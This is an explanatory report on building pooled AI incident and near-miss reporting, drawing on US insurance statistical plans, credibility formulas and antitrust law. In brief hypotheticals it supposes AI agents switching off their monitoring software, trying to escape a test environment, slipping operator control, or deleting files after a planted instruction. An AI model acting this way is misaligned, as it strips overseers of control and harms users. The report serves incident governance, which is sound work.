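# Pooled Reporting of AI Incidents and Near Misses: Lessons from Insurance Statistical Plans

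## Incidents, near misses and the records AI has now

In pooled incident reporting, competing organisations send records of their failures, in one format, to a shared body that combines them. US insurers do this with their losses because state regulators require it. The companies that train AI models (developers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) have no equivalent. Each knows what went wrong on its own systems but learns about failures elsewhere mostly from the news.

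Pooling records matters most for rare failures. Suppose five developers each run an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, a million times in a month. Each finds a single run in which the agent switched off the software that was monitoring it. At the 95% confidence level, one event in a million runs is consistent with a true rate as low as one in forty million or as high as five or six in a million, so the engineers who found it can't tell whether it was a fluke or a recurring problem. The pooled records contain five events in five million runs, which is consistent with a rate between about one in three million and a little over two in a million. The top of the range is now about seven times the bottom, down from more than two hundred times. Pooling also lets people see that the same failure occurred at all five developers.

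Suppose, to define some terms, that five rival courier firms all drive the same model of van. At one firm the brakes fail on a hill and the van rolls into a parked car, which is an *incident*. At another the brakes fail but the driver stops with the handbrake, which is a *near miss*, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. *Exposure* is the amount of activity that could have produced such events, here the miles driven. Without it, nobody can tell whether a firm with three crashes has worse vans than a firm with one or just has more of them on the road. If the firms agree to report every brake failure, brake failure is the *trigger*, the condition that makes an event reportable. The records they collect on a common form are a *pool*.

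For AI, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit its operator had set, and exposure might be measured in conversations or agent runs. Exposure is easy to overlook, but incident counts are hard to interpret without it. Deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The total number of deaths would show a smaller improvement because people fly much more now.

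### Rival definitions

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted the lack of consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main proposed definitions and found that they still differed on whether an incident requires actual harm.

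The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the editors record it. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage.

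In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "incident" as an event that actually caused harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which is a much looser category than a near miss. In April 2026, for example, the monitor listed the start of production of Tesla's driverless taxi as a hazard, although nothing had gone wrong.

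A third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), includes potential harm but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, defines an incident as an event "that becomes public". A failure that a company keeps to itself isn't an incident under that definition. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier-model law use narrower terms, tied mostly to serious harm.

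It is also unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many deployments of one model, is one incident or many. If two record-keepers answer this differently, one could report many times more incidents than the other from the same events.

The US government started from a different place in October 2026. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, what matters is whether an agent slipped its operator's control, and harm need not come into it. (US federal documents now call AI "super intelligence", as the NSA (2026) did in announcing this guidance, and the term has reached the names of government offices.)

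The agencies define a *control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set a task's scope or ensure human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts whether or not anyone outside the organisation is harmed. A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

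The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that someone hid in a web page (a prompt injection), or acts on a backdoor that someone planted in the model, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not count them as a control incident. This rule separates hacking from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developer or operator did not intend. It leaves at least one awkward case, in which an agent starts out obeying an attacker and then goes further than the attacker asked.

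NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may have caused a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

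The choice of definition affects which events get recorded. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it. The AI Incident Database would probably leave this out because a safeguard held. The OECD might call it a hazard, but only if a newspaper reported it. Under the federal definitions it is at least a plausible control near-miss, and a record of it would be useful to anyone looking for early signs of misalignment. But the federal guidance is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported, and the agencies left severity scores for future work. For now, each company largely decides for itself how bad an action must be to count as "significant".

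### The public databases

Editors of the AI Incident Database build its entries from press stories, official releases and other public documents, and they record allegations without ruling on their truth. By September 2026, the incident numbers on its front page had reached 1697 (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). Five recent entries on that page give an idea of the range. Two were about police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track women they were involved with. A third was about a man who allegedly made fake sexual images of a former neighbour, and a fourth was about a student who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. Only the fifth, about a medical note-taking tool that reportedly added invented drug use to a patient's record, involved a system going wrong without anyone misusing it. This scope is sensible for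 a catalogue of harm but inconvenient for a reader who wants to know how often agents overstep their limits.

The AIAAIC Repository works in much the same way, with human curators and public submissions. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the databases in September 2026 and grouped records of the same event. They counted 2,872 incidents since 2016 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and another 6,129 from the OECD's monitor.

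That monitor is automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related clusters a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. By late April 2026 the monitor held about 14,557 entries, including hazards. Some of its classifications are strange. For example, it recorded an incident when a South Korean securities firm's system had blocked fraud, with the machine-written explanation that the system had played a pivotal role in preventing harm. The monitor may also count an event more than once, since the software is likely to treat an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event.

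The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to assign each incident in the AI Incident Database a severity and a list of possible causes, based on the database's reports. It adds no incidents of its own.

The databases cannot give a rate of AI failures because they do not record how much AI systems are used. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported a 50% year-on-year rise in reports of AI-related incidents. According to the OECD monitor's page a few months later, incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither shows whether AI systems are failing more often per use. The OECD figure measures how much of the news about AI concerns incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is therefore useful as a study of how media attention shifts between themes.

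Even the raw counts do not show how many incidents happened in a given period. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 109 new incident numbers between February and April 2026 and warned that not all of them described events from those months. One of the police cases on the September front page is based on a local news story from October 2022.

Near misses are the most likely to go unrecorded in a system that depends on the press, because the press seldom covers disasters that didn't happen. In an older exercise, coders classified 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database as 41 cases of harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI, though they describe such systems as standard in mature high-risk industries.

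*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that finding out why an agent failed requires its activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. Public databases rarely have any of this. They also usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, because developers regard such material as sensitive. These gaps make it hard to apply the federal definition of a control incident. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's files, whether the event was a control incident depends on whether the agent had just read a malicious email telling it to delete them, and a news report will often not include that detail.

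Developers could fill the gap but mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who began work on the AI Incident Database eight years earlier, writes that he had expected companies and governments to collect and share their own incident data, but that this had not happened as he hoped. He attributes companies' reluctance mainly to liability, because a candid written account of a harm and its causes is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. Companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, so the data for a pool probably already exist under names that don't include the word "harm".

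Developers already share some information with each other. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a federal workshop, describes the channel that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs for vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), presented at the same workshop, proposed a compulsory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports, with a de-identified channel for engineers who fear repercussions. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had called for a national incident database some months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

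### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States already have to disclose material risks and events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI failures appear in those filings. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months.

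Four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in a filing. For three more, a filing mentioned a related lawsuit or regulatory action without properly describing the event, so at most seven were disclosed. For another 278, filings contained general risk language about the same kind of technology or harm, though the language matched both for only 84 of them. Nothing related was found for the remaining 22. To test the search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents that had seemed undisclosed and found no missed disclosures.

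This does not show that anyone broke the law, as Chincholikar and Chawla note. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single bad answer from a chatbot is too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve formal legal proceedings or large sums, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car unit. More severe incidents were not detectably more likely to be disclosed, but a test based on seven cases could hardly have detected a difference.

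Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar result in a larger sample. Of the 1,901 incidents they could compare with filings from before and after the event, companies had reported 33, or 1.7%. The two samples overlap because both draw on the AI Incident Database, so this is not a full replication. Although companies rarely report specific incidents, their general warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk was missing from the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

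Filings also don't help with unlisted companies. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave private developers out of their comparison, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

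## Insurance statistical plans: how rival insurers are made to report alike

US insurers have far less choice about what they report, whether or not they are publicly listed. Companies that sell car, home or business insurance must send records of their premiums and losses to a *statistical agent*, an organisation that pools them. The agent's instructions, called a *statistical plan*, specify which data to send, which codes to use and when to send the data.

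State regulators want the data mainly to judge prices. By law, an insurer's rates must not be inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory. Annual accounts are a poor basis for judging this, because the claims in one year's accounts often come from policies the insurer sold in earlier years. Statistical data match losses with the premiums for the same or similar policies.

Most of the common rules are in the *Statistical Handbook of Data Available to Insurance Regulators* (2012), published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association. The handbook covers 20 lines of insurance, including aircraft, crops and glass, and sets minimum requirements that a state can adopt. NAIC's Statistical Data (C) Working Group is revising the 2012 edition, and the group's web page lists its next call on the changes for 7 December 2026.

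### Compulsion

The legal duty dates from 1946, when NAIC adopted model laws for the states to copy. Congress had given state-regulated insurance a partial exemption from antitrust law the year before. Under these models, each state's insurance commissioner "shall" issue statistical plans, and every insurer must follow them when recording and reporting its losses. Every state except California passed laws on this pattern. NAIC's current model and the laws of several states now use "may" instead of "shall", but the requirements are still similar in most states.

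Washington State makes reporting a condition of doing business. The Washington Administrative Code's *Insurers must report statistical experience* (2006) requires an insurer to send its data to an agent the commissioner has designated, follow the Handbook's data-quality procedures, and run its own checks for accuracy. Whenever an insurer files new rates for a line of insurance, it must also name its agent for that line.

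An insurer that refuses to report can lose its licence, but the usual penalties are much milder. NYCIRB, the board that collects workers' compensation data in New York, charges $100 a month for each report that is seriously late or still has unresolved errors, and $200 a month if the problem persists. A committee of Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers (2026), a Massachusetts motor-insurance body, voted to penalise the insurer Hanover $1,000 per submission for errors in its towing and labour loss data, but agreed to collect the money only if Hanover had not fixed the problem by November. Dishonesty is more serious, and New York's insurance law, as published by FindLaw, makes it a violation with its own penalty to wilfully withhold data or give false data that affects anyone's premium.

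Small insurers are excused from full reporting on some lines of insurance. NAIC reasons that the trouble and delay of collecting full data from them would outweigh the benefit. In Washington, a company must report on dwelling-fire insurance if it has more than $100,000 of premium from that line in the state, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Premium thresholds for statistical reporting*. NAIC expects companies below a threshold to send simpler data under the state's own plan, but Washington has never adopted one, so reporting is optional for them. Private car insurance has no threshold, so every company must report on it, however small.

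### From insurer to agent to regulator

Few state insurance departments are equipped to process raw data from every insurer, so they designate agents to do it. According to NAIC's June minutes, four agents took part in the 2026 revision of the Handbook: the American Association of Insurance Services, Insurance Services Office (ISO), Independent Statistical Services and the National Independent Statistical Service. Separate organisations collect data on workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are hurt at work.

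The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Reporting of Statistical Data by Property and Casualty Insurance Companies* (2016) sets out the reporting process for lines other than motor insurance. A statistical agent writes a statistical plan and files it with the commissioner, who has 30 days to reject it. Insurers then report under the plan at least once a year. The agent checks their data, has them correct any errors, and gives the commissioner a combined report. If an insurer's data have been incomplete, inaccurate or unreasonable in more than four of the past eight quarters, the agent must tell the commissioner. The commissioner can also examine the agent, and can suspend its authority if it has let bad data through.

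Under the same rule, the commissioner can see all the data, but the agent needs an insurer's written consent to show its data to anyone else. The regular combined reports are public, and the agent must normally present them so that nobody can work out a single company's unpublished figures. Each report lists the insurers whose data it contains and any that agreed to take part but whose data are missing. These rules apply in Massachusetts, and NAIC leaves confidentiality to each state's law.

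New York's statute, in FindLaw's text, also makes the consolidated results available to insurers, so a company that reports its claims can learn from other companies' claims.

Insurers need to use the common format only for the data they report. NYCIRB lets them keep their internal records in any form and with any codes they like, as long as they can produce the required data on time. Developers could likewise keep bug reports and user complaints in their existing systems and use a common format only for what they report.

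### What a record contains

Prevosto, in *Statistical Plans for Property/Casualty Insurers*, describes the records from the agent's side, as an actuary at ISO. One of her examples is a home-insurance policy that the fictional ABC Insurance Company enters in its books in December 1995. The policy runs for a year from 15 February 1996. To add a claim to her example, suppose that a fire damages the kitchen on 9 November 1996. ABC pays $6,000 in December and expects to pay another $4,000 when the repairs are finished. The main fields would look like this:

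| Field | Premium record | Loss records | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting date | 12/95 | 12/96 | Comparing the data with ABC's annual accounts |
| Inception date | 2/96 | 2/96 | Checking the codes against those valid when cover began |
| Effective and expiration dates | 2/96 and 2/97 | None | Spreading the premium over time and calculating exposure |
| Loss date | None | 9 November 1996 | Assigning the loss to a year |
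| Amount | Premium charged | $6,000 paid, $4,000 outstanding | Comparing losses with premiums |
| Territory | State and rating territory | Same as premium record | Comparing places |
| Class | Policy form, construction type, fire-protection code, amount of insurance, deductible | Same as premium record | Comparing similar homes |
| Cause and count | None | Fire, one claim | Measuring how often each type of loss happens |

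The agent uses the dates to assign premiums and losses to years. About seven-eighths of the policy's term falls in 1996, so the agent counts that share of the premium towards 1996 and the rest towards 1997. It counts the whole fire loss towards 1996, whenever ABC pays for it. If the last repair bill comes to $3,500 and ABC pays it in February 1997, the company sends another loss record with a new accounting date but the original loss date, and the outstanding amount falls to zero. If the maker of a faulty cooker later reimburses ABC, the company reports the money as a negative payment.

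The agent also calculates exposure from the dates. A house insured for a year is one house-year, and a car insured for six months is half a car-year, so ABC doesn't have to report exposure separately. Business insurance is harder, because exposure may be the customer's payroll or sales, which nobody knows until the year is over. In another of Prevosto's examples, a firm estimates its annual sales at $1 million and pays a deposit, and the insurer then audits its actual sales every quarter. That policy produces six records: one for the deposit, four for the audits, and one to cancel the deposit. The denominator of the loss rate therefore starts as an estimate that the insurer has to correct later.

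Most of the class fields follow a principle that Prevosto calls "code-as-rated", under which insurers report the same categories they used to set the price. If a company charges more for a wooden house than for a brick one, it already knows which kind each customer has and has a financial reason to get it right. Data a company collects only for the agent tend to be worse. ISO has made exceptions to the principle. It collected postcodes for homes before using them in its pricing work, to find out whether they would be useful, and it lets insurers combine some minor coverages to save labour.

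The principle is harder to apply when companies stop pricing alike. The fire-protection code is for the grade of the local fire service, but some home insurers no longer use the standard grades. The May 2026 minutes of NAIC's *Statistical Data (C) Working Group* (2026) record that regulators agreed to add a code for those companies and to tell insurers that use a different scale to pick the closest equivalent. AI companies would face this problem from the start, since each has its own internal categories for failures and they have nothing like a shared price list to make those categories consistent.

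The records in the table belong to a *transaction plan*, in which the insurer reports each policy, change and payment separately, usually every quarter. Under a *summary plan*, the insurer adds up its own data and sends totals, for example by state, class and coverage. This is cheaper, but it limits later analysis to the categories chosen in advance. Prevosto gives the example of an actuary who needs to price liability cover up to $100,000 when insurers have summarised their losses up to $25,000. The totals don't include the figures the actuary needs, so the agent may have to collect the data again.

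### Checking the data

A common format is of little use if companies fill it in carelessly, so NAIC devotes a section of the Handbook to data quality. Insurers may leave a field incomplete for a while, but they may not let staff knowingly miscode a policy or loss just to get it into the computer system.

The agent then runs several tests, starting with *control totals*. With each batch, the insurer reports the number of records and claims and the total premium and loss. If the agent's own totals differ by more than rounding error, the agent returns the batch. This test catches records lost in transit, but it can't catch claims the insurer never included.

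To find those, the agent compares the statistical data with the insurer's annual statement, the accounts it files with regulators. Once a year, for each line of insurance in each state, the insurer must explain any gap in premiums or paid losses that exceeds 1% or $10,000, whichever is greater. A company with $3 million of home-insurance premium in a state can therefore leave up to $30,000 unexplained. To hide a large paid claim from the agent, an insurer would have to falsify its accounts as well. AI developers publish no comparable total that anyone could use to check a count of incidents.

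*Validity checks* detect codes that are missing, impossible, or impossible in combination, such as a postcode in the wrong state. The insurer must correct records until those with such errors account for less than 5% of its premiums and less than 5% of its losses, or less than $10,000 if that is more. If a $20,000 loss has the wrong territory code, NAIC counts the whole $20,000 as an error, but if only the dollar amount is wrong, it counts just the difference. NAIC expects the 5% limit to produce an actual error rate of perhaps 1% or 2%. Agents must warn an insurer when its errors reach half the limit.

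An insurer could pass all of these tests by putting every customer in the same valid class. *Reasonability checks* are meant to catch such systematic errors. The agent compares each company's data with its own past data and with the combined data of other insurers. It looks for business concentrated in one or two codes, losses with no matching premium, claim counts that are too high or low for the exposure, and sudden shifts between periods. Some odd data are correct, because some insurers cover only truckers or motorcycles. Thresholds that are too tight make companies waste money rechecking good data, while thresholds that are too loose let bad data through. NAIC tells agents to adjust their thresholds each year based on experience.

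Insurers must answer any query that the agent marks as critical. They must also look for the cause of an error if it could affect many records, and the NAIC does not let them give the lack of a check as the cause. If an insurer's data remain doubtful, the agent can leave them out of its report but must tell the regulator which company it excluded and roughly how large that company is. Regulators do not normally punish a single lapse unless the insurer consciously disregarded the standards.

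Workers' compensation has its own tests instead of these. When NYCIRB marks a report "Accepted with Warnings", the report stays open until the insurer corrects the data or gives an explanation that the board accepts. The monthly fines apply to these reports too, so an insurer can't meet the deadline by sending in bad data.

### Why insurers need each other's claims

According to NAIC, virtually no insurer can learn enough about every part of its business from its own claims, which helps justify all this work. Even a large company runs short when it divides its claims by territory and class. A car insurer with 100,000 claims a year, spread evenly over 50 territories and 20 classes of driver, has only 100 claims in each combination.

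Actuaries call the weight that a body of data deserves its *credibility*, written Z, which runs from 0 to 1. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the basic formula:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × wider experience

The wider experience might be the average for all insurers. A company can rely on its own data when Z is 1 and should ignore them when Z is 0.

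To decide how many claims deserve full weight, actuaries choose how much chance variation they will tolerate. One common choice is that the number of claims should fall within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time. Suppose that claims follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If the expected number of claims is n, its standard deviation is then √n. When n is large the distribution is close to normal, which puts 90% of outcomes within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The requirement is therefore that 1.645 × √n should be no more than 0.05 × n, and the smallest n that meets it is

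n₀ = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

With fewer claims than this, the data get partial credibility:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

An insurer with 120 claims has a Z of √(120 / 1,082), or about 0.33. Ten such insurers together have 1,200 claims, enough for a Z of 1. Suppose one of the ten had its 120 claims in 2,000 car-years, a rate of 6 per 100 car-years, while the pool averages 5. The best estimate of that insurer's rate under this method is about 5.3, so most of its apparent bad record may be chance.

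The square root keeps small bodies of data from making the estimate jump around. The variance of an average based on n claims is proportional to 1/n. Multiplying the average by Z multiplies its variance by Z², which is n/1,082. The n cancels, so the company's own data add no more random variation to the estimate than 1,082 claims would at full weight.

The result assumes that claims are independent, that the ten insurers face the same underlying risk, and that the wider experience is fairly stable. If one insurer covers mostly taxis, the pooled rate will mix different risks, however precise it is, which is why the class codes matter so much. If claims come in clusters, so that the variance is twice the mean, the standard doubles to about 2,160 claims. AI failures might well cluster, because a fault in one version of a model can show up in thousands of places at once.

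The 1,082 figure also applies only to how often claims happen, and their cost varies much more. In an exercise from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012), the standard deviation of claim size is 1.5 times the mean, which raises the number of claims needed to 1,082 × (1 + 1.5²), or about 3,500. A territory with 1,780 claims over five years then has a Z of only about 0.71.

The 5% and 90% figures are arbitrary, and a stricter actuary could require more claims. The method is also designed to produce stable estimates, which aren't always the most accurate. Open Actuarial Textbooks describes an alternative, Bühlmann credibility, which sets the weight by comparing the random variation in one policyholder's losses with the real differences between policyholders. Both methods give more weight to larger amounts of data, and few companies have enough data of their own.

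### How a new hazard gets a code

Pooled data can reveal a new kind of loss only if insurers can mark it. Workers' compensation plans describe each injury with three codes, for the part of the body, the nature of the injury and its cause. Before the pandemic there was no code for COVID-19. Insurers could have used "contagious disease" or "respiratory disorders", but then nobody could have separated the COVID-19 claims from the rest.

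The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which runs the plan used in most states, moved quickly. Its *Data Reporting–COVID-19 Coronavirus–Claim Reporting Requirements* (2020), dated 24 March, told insurers to mark COVID-19 claims with catastrophe number 12 and a new code, 83, for both nature and cause of injury. Code 83 needed approval from state regulators. Three weeks later, NCCI's *Announcement of Item U-1401* (2020) reported that it had filed the change with regulators in 36 states and the District of Columbia. An industry body that keeps injury codes uniform had already approved the two codes, and the independent bureaus in other states were also adopting them.

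The codes applied to accidents from 1 December 2019 onwards, so they also covered claims from before the codes existed. When vaccination began to lead to claims, NCCI's *Item U-1402* (2021) added nature code 38, for an adverse reaction to a vaccination. It also expanded the description of an existing cause code, "absorption, ingestion or inhalation", instead of creating a new one. The full list reflects earlier concerns too, with separate codes for asbestosis, black lung, AIDS, hepatitis C and diseases related to video display terminals.

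The code took a few weeks to create, but the figures took longer to arrive. NCCI began including the catastrophe number in its main financial data requests only in the 2021 reporting season, for figures as they stood at the end of 2020. The detailed policy-by-policy reports take longer still. On NYCIRB's timetable, the insurer values the losses on a policy 18 months after the month it took effect and files the first report within another two months. A worker who caught COVID-19 in April 2020, under a policy that began in January, would first appear in those data in the summer or autumn of 2021. NCCI also had a faster channel, a quarterly request for data on payments for lost wages, and told insurers to use the new codes there too.

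Other changes take years. In May 2026 the working group revising the Handbook agreed to make wildfire a separate type of loss from other fires in home insurance. NAIC's minutes show why such decisions are slow. One agent insisted that every agent make the same change, and ISO warned against categories that were too fine. The group decided against adding a code for catastrophes because insurers define them differently, and one regulator pointed out that the date of a loss would usually identify the event.

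A month earlier, according to NAIC's April minutes, an agent's representative had asked whether the regulators wanted to know what caused the loss or what caused the fire. If lightning sets a house alight, the fire caused the loss and the lightning caused the fire. Arizona's regulators wanted the cause of the fire, and others agreed that it would be useful. In May, however, the group decided to combine fires caused by lightning with other fires, and to record lightning separately only when it did damage without a fire. The cause of an AI failure is at least as ambiguous. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the cause could be the deletion command, a misleading instruction or something in the model's training, and people filling in a form would need to know which to report.

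The working group is also designing a plan for pet insurance from scratch. NAIC's minutes for December 2025 record that the regulators asked an actuary which facts about a pet affect its costs. They discussed the pet's age, its breed and the type of vet, and decided they needed less detail on claim counts than another regulatory return already collects. Once the regulators agree on a field, it will usually apply only to future policies, and NAIC warns that agents may need several years to produce meaningful data from it.

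### What statistical plans miss

Much of the delay is deliberate, because claims take time to arrive and settle, and a report made too early will understate them. NAIC recommends that agents report damage to private cars by the end of the following year, injuries that drivers cause to other people within three months after that, and general business liability by 31 March of the third year after the policy year. Agents then update the liability figures every year, because some claims appear long after the policy expires. In New York, insurers report on each workers' compensation policy ten times, and the last report is due more than ten years after the policy began.

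Regulators who need an earlier warning can use *Fast Track* reports, which come out 60 to 75 days after the end of each quarter. Statistical agents save time by collecting only summary figures, and only from the largest insurers, but the premiums and losses in a report then come from different policies. When a company is selling many new policies in a growing market, its premiums rise before the claims come in, so its results can seem to improve while the true loss rate stays the same or gets worse. The use of AI agents is growing much faster than home insurance, so a quick count of incidents per run could have the same flaw if some failures take months to be discovered.

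Statistical plans collect almost no data on near misses. Under NCCI's plan, insurers report a claim if they have paid something on it, expect to, or have spent money handling it. They leave out any claim that closes without payment or expense before the first report is due. If a worker slips on an oily floor and is unhurt, the data will include neither the slip nor the hazard that caused it. According to NAIC's minutes, ISO has proposed in the current revision of the Handbook that car insurers also report how many claims they closed without payment. That would capture some events closer to near misses, but only if somebody made a claim. The plans also omit losses that no policy covers, which will include AI losses where insurers have excluded them.

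The data also depend on the judgement of the person who first classified the risk. This is usually an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure a customer and at what price. NAIC acknowledges in a footnote that if an underwriter puts a customer in the wrong class, the statistical system is unlikely to detect the error unless the class is implausible. Other people have to find such errors by auditing the customer's premium or examining the insurer's files. An AI company would make the same kind of mistake if it recorded a control incident as an ordinary software bug, and its report could pass every automatic check.

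## Antitrust law: why insurers may pool loss data and what AI developers may share

Under a statistical plan, competing insurers share detailed information about their costs, which in many industries would invite an antitrust lawsuit. Insurers can do this because Congress gave them a partial exemption from antitrust law in 1945. AI developers have no such exemption, so what they can share depends on general antitrust law and on how much risk their lawyers will accept.

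### How insurers got their exemption

Fire insurers in the early 1900s often set their rates together. New York's legislature investigated, and in 1910 its Merritt Committee recommended combining the companies' statistics. According to the NAIC, the aim was to make it easier to monitor insurers' solvency and evaluate their rates.

NAIC also mentions a 1925 Supreme Court ruling in favour of exchanging cost and price information, without naming the case. It is probably *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*. In that case, a trade association calculated the average cost of making floorboards and sent it to its members, along with freight rates and figures on past sales. The Court found this lawful because the members had not agreed on prices, the sales were already complete, and buyers could read the figures in trade journals.

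The ruling had no direct effect on insurers, because the Court had held since 1869 that selling insurance was not commerce and was therefore outside federal control. The Court reversed this position in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), after federal prosecutors charged nearly 200 fire insurers in six southern states with fixing rates and boycotting companies that would not join them. Once federal antitrust law applied to insurance, nobody could be sure that any joint activity, including pooling claims data, was legal.

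Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law, but only to the extent that state law regulates it. The states therefore had a strong reason to pass the NAIC's model laws of 1946, which supplied the regulation and expressly permitted insurers to collect data together. The exemption does not cover boycott, coercion or intimidation.

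The Supreme Court considered the boycott exception in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states had accused insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) of forcing ISO, the statistical agent that also wrote the industry's standard liability policies, to reduce the coverage in those policies. Some reinsurers had allegedly threatened to withdraw cover from insurers that kept using the old wording. The Court held that companies commit a boycott if they refuse unrelated business to force someone to accept contract terms, but not if they merely agree on terms and refuse to sell on any others. Some of the states' claims met that test, so the case could continue.

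The pressure was more effective because ISO collected claims data separately for each standard policy, and most insurers could not afford to use a policy that ISO no longer supported with data. In the settlement that followed, ISO changed its board so that insurers no longer controlled it. A body that collects AI incident reports would have less power over what companies can sell, but developers on its board could still try to define incidents in ways that make their own models look better.

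### Past losses and future prices

ISO used to publish advisory rates, which were complete suggested prices. In 1989 it announced that it would publish *loss costs* instead. A loss cost covers expected claims and the expense of handling them, but not the insurer's other expenses or profit. Suppose the pooled data give a loss cost of $300 a year for a certain kind of house. An insurer that needs 35% of its premium for other expenses and profit charges 300 / (1 − 0.35), or about $462. A competitor that needs 25% charges $400. If ISO had suggested a full price of $450, both might have charged that.

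Data on past losses is safer to share than rates or prices because it is less useful to a cartel. Companies that collude to keep prices high need a target price and a way to detect anyone who undercuts it. Advisory rates provide the target, and current prices for named customers show who is charging less. An average of last year's fire losses does neither, but it helps a small insurer enter a market where it has no claims data of its own.

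Loss costs are still partly a shared forecast, because ISO adjusts past losses for expected changes such as rising repair bills. If ISO overestimates those changes, every insurer that relies on its figures starts from a number that is too high.

The Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act, signed in January 2021, removed most of health insurers' McCarran-Ferguson exemption but kept it for agreements "to collect, compile, or disseminate historical loss data", which the Act defines as "information respecting claims paid, or reserves held for claims reported". It also kept the exemption for agreements "to determine a loss development factor applicable to historical loss data". This factor adjusts past losses to estimate what insurers will eventually pay on them. If claims reported at $10,000 usually end up costing $10,500, the factor is 1.05.

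Health insurers also kept protection for standard policy forms that nobody has to use, and for actuarial services that do not restrain trade. They may work together to complete the record of past losses, but the Act does not separately protect forecasts of future losses, so an agreement on those must qualify under the vaguer clause on actuarial services.

A similar exemption for AI could protect agreements to collect, compile or disseminate records of past incidents and near misses, along with the exposure data needed to calculate incident rates. It could also allow joint estimates of past incidents not yet discovered. It would not cover prices or plans for future models. Congress could not copy the insurance wording unchanged, because that wording preserves an exemption that depends on state regulation.

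### How courts judge exchanges of information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two standards courts use. Courts treat price fixing and dividing up markets as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. When competitors exchange information without agreeing on prices, courts usually apply the rule of reason.

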